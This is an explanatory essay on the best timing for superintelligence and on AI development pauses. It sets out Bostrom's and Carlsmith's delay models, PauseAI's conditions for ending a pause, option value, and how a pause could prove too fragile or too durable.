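Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how long it is worth delaying superintelligence. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart disease who must decide when to have a risky operation. About 62 million people die every year, and he assumes that safe superintelligence would lead to medicine that could prevent most of those deaths. He considers only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view.

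In the simplest version, people either build superintelligence immediately or never. They have an average of 40 years left to live without it. If it goes well, they live for about 1,400 years on average, as they would if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If it kills everyone with probability x, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true if x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

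Waiting is also an option, and it brings the acceptable risk down. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after it. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀, and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate r. The best length of delay is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

If the formula gives a negative number, people should not wait at all. Otherwise they should wait until another year of research would prevent fewer deaths than another year without superintelligence would cause.

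A short delay makes sense if safety research is either very fast or very slow. If the risk falls quickly, the work is soon done, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little. In most of the cases Bostrom considers, the best delay is less than ten years. He would put most of the delay at the end of development, when researchers have a finished system to study but have not yet deployed it widely, and he sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to advance fastest in the weeks and months after such a system exists.

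If safety research is slow, the result depends on how people value future years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates a case in which the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent of its value each year. If people value all future years equally, the best choice is to launch at once. If they discount future years by 3 per cent a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years, because centuries of extra life in the distant future no longer outweigh a 50 per cent chance of dying now.

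In the model, the best launch date also differs from person to person. Old and sick people should prefer an earlier launch, since they may not survive a delay. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom writes that he would not claim the person-affecting view is correct. In 2003 Bostrom had considered the interests of all possible future people and reached a very different result, that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

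### How much must a year of waiting achieve?

Carlsmith accepts the basic reasoning but disputes the figures. Bostrom gets a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high, and gets 0.75 per cent by dividing the roughly 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people. He seems to be right about short delays. Most people die in old age, so at present rates fewer than a tenth of the people now alive will die in the next decade. At a constant 2.5 per cent a year, more than a fifth would.

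Carlsmith asks the same question about civilisation as a whole. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year, or roughly 10 per cent a century. If safe superintelligence would remove both kinds of danger, a year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than a threshold somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

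The delay depends heavily on the choice of background rate. Without discounting the future, Bostrom's formula gives the following delays for each rate.

| Starting risk from AI | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay at 2.5% a year | At 0.75% a year | At 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | None | 16 years |
| 5% | A half | 7 months | 2.4 years | 5 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
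| 20% | A half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7 years |
| 80% | A tenth | 14 years | 25 years | 42 years |
| 80% | A half | 4.6 years | 6.4 years | 9 years |

The 0.75 per cent column probably overstates the longest delays, since people now young would age during the wait and die at higher rates. The 0.1 per cent column counts only the chance that civilisation survives and leaves out deaths from ordinary causes in the meantime.

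Carlsmith gives future generations a lot of weight because extinction would prevent all of their lives, and he thinks ignoring them here would be a glaring moral omission. A delay matters to them mainly because some other catastrophe might happen first. Critics reply that there are so many possible future people that the interests of the billions alive today become negligible in such a calculation. The middle column partly answers this objection, because it counts only living people and still favours waiting more than a decade in some cases.

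Neither calculation justifies a pause of unlimited length. Safety research would probably yield less each year, while the background danger would continue and might grow if biological weapons became easier to make. Carlsmith therefore objects to advocates who want to keep a pause until there is formal proof or near-total agreement that AI is safe. A government following his reasoning would lift the pause once another year of waiting no longer reduced the total danger, even if some risk remained.

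### Conditions that nobody can meet

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes to address the fear of a permanent ban by stating in advance what would end the pause. The campaign group wants a pause with no fixed length that would end once developers can build provably safe AI. It would cover only the largest general models, so work on medical image classifiers and similar systems could continue.

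A stated condition is better than none, but it protects against a permanent pause only if somebody can meet it. California's condition on nuclear waste was clear, but it has not been met. PauseAI demands proof, a standard that would block AI for decades according to the 2023 forecast. A government that wanted the pause to end would have to accept a lower standard and some risk of ending the pause too early.

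Another contributor to the 2023 debate proposed that developers stop only when a model shows specified dangerous abilities, and resume once they show they can control them. Such a pause has few drawbacks until the danger is near, and it lets researchers study better models. But it relies heavily on good tests and on catching a dangerous model before anybody steals it.

### What is the option to wait worth?

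Defenders of a long pause often argue that people should above all avoid irreversible mistakes such as extinction, since lawmakers can repeal an unnecessary ban. But waiting can also cause irreversible losses, as Bostrom's model illustrates, because people die during an unnecessary pause. Their deaths are still a smaller loss than the deaths of everyone, so the argument favours caution, but not without limit.

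In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a more exact version of this idea. They considered whether to build on wild land whose future value is unknown. If construction is irreversible and people expect to learn more, leaving the land alone has extra value, even for someone who does not mind risk, because it keeps the choice open. This extra value is now called option value.

Suppose that building a powerful AI brings a gain of 10 if it is safe, which has a probability of 80 per cent, and a loss of 30 if it is not. Building now is worth

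0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

on average, so it looks worthwhile. But suppose a pause costs 1 and reveals whether the AI is safe. People can then build only if it is, and waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7

The pause is valuable because what people learn during it can change the decision. If nobody learned anything, waiting would be worth only 2 − 1 = 1, less than building now.

Lawmakers must also be able to lift the pause. If they would do so after good news with probability L, waiting is worth 8L − 1, which exceeds the value of building now, 2, only if L is above 37.5 per cent. Suppose instead that they would certainly lift the pause after good news, but there is an even chance that somebody breaks it before the answer arrives. If a breach is no more dangerous than building now, the pause is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 1 = 4, which is still more than 2. If a breach means that a reckless developer builds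 the AI, the pause could be worse than building now.

In Bostrom's more detailed model of learning, the danger of the system is unknown at first, and researchers test it each time their work cuts the risk by another fifth. Under the best plan, developers launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom stresses that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

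### Too fragile or too durable?

A pause would collapse under conditions opposite to those that would make it last forever. It is fragile if a single breach, missed renewal or withdrawal is enough to end it. It can become permanent only if no important country is able to leave or cheat, and the people who could lift it do not.

| Where the pause applies | It lapses unless renewed | It continues unless repealed |
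|---|---|---|
| One country | Likely to end early | May last too long at home while others develop AI |
| Every country able to build, each free to leave | One government can end it | Likely to last longer, but a determined government can still leave |
| Every country able to build, with no practical way out | One failed renewal ends it | Could delay AI everywhere for decades |

Bostrom ranks pauses similarly. A company that slows down by using up its lead runs little risk of stopping AI for good, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatizes the idea of superintelligence. A strictly enforced worldwide ban carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere.

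A permanent pause would also be the hardest to maintain. The 2023 forecaster argued that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government with intrusive surveillance, because training would become so cheap that small groups could do it. A critic answered that people and states would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted that. Another thought governments could avoid mass surveillance by also restricting chip improvements and research on algorithms. If the first critic is right, a permanent pause is unlikely because enforcing it would require too much surveillance. If cheap monitoring ever made enforcement easy, that protection against a permanent pause would disappear.

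A pause can also last too long for those who obey it while failing to stop others. Germany's nuclear phase-out closed German reactors while France kept its own running. Similarly, an AI ban could hold back law-abiding companies for decades while a secret project continued. The country with the ban would lose the benefits of AI without avoiding the danger, and its lawmakers might not find out until the project succeeded. An expiry date would free the companies that obeyed but would not stop the secret project.

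Even well-informed officials might put off the end of a pause indefinitely. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps hesitating at the edge of cold water. Each year the danger of resuming is immediate and the benefits lie in the future, so waiting one more year looks sensible. The decision-makers may also always be healthy enough to wait, because those who were not have died. He expects competition between countries to prevent indefinite delay in most cases, but not if a single international body could decide when development resumes.
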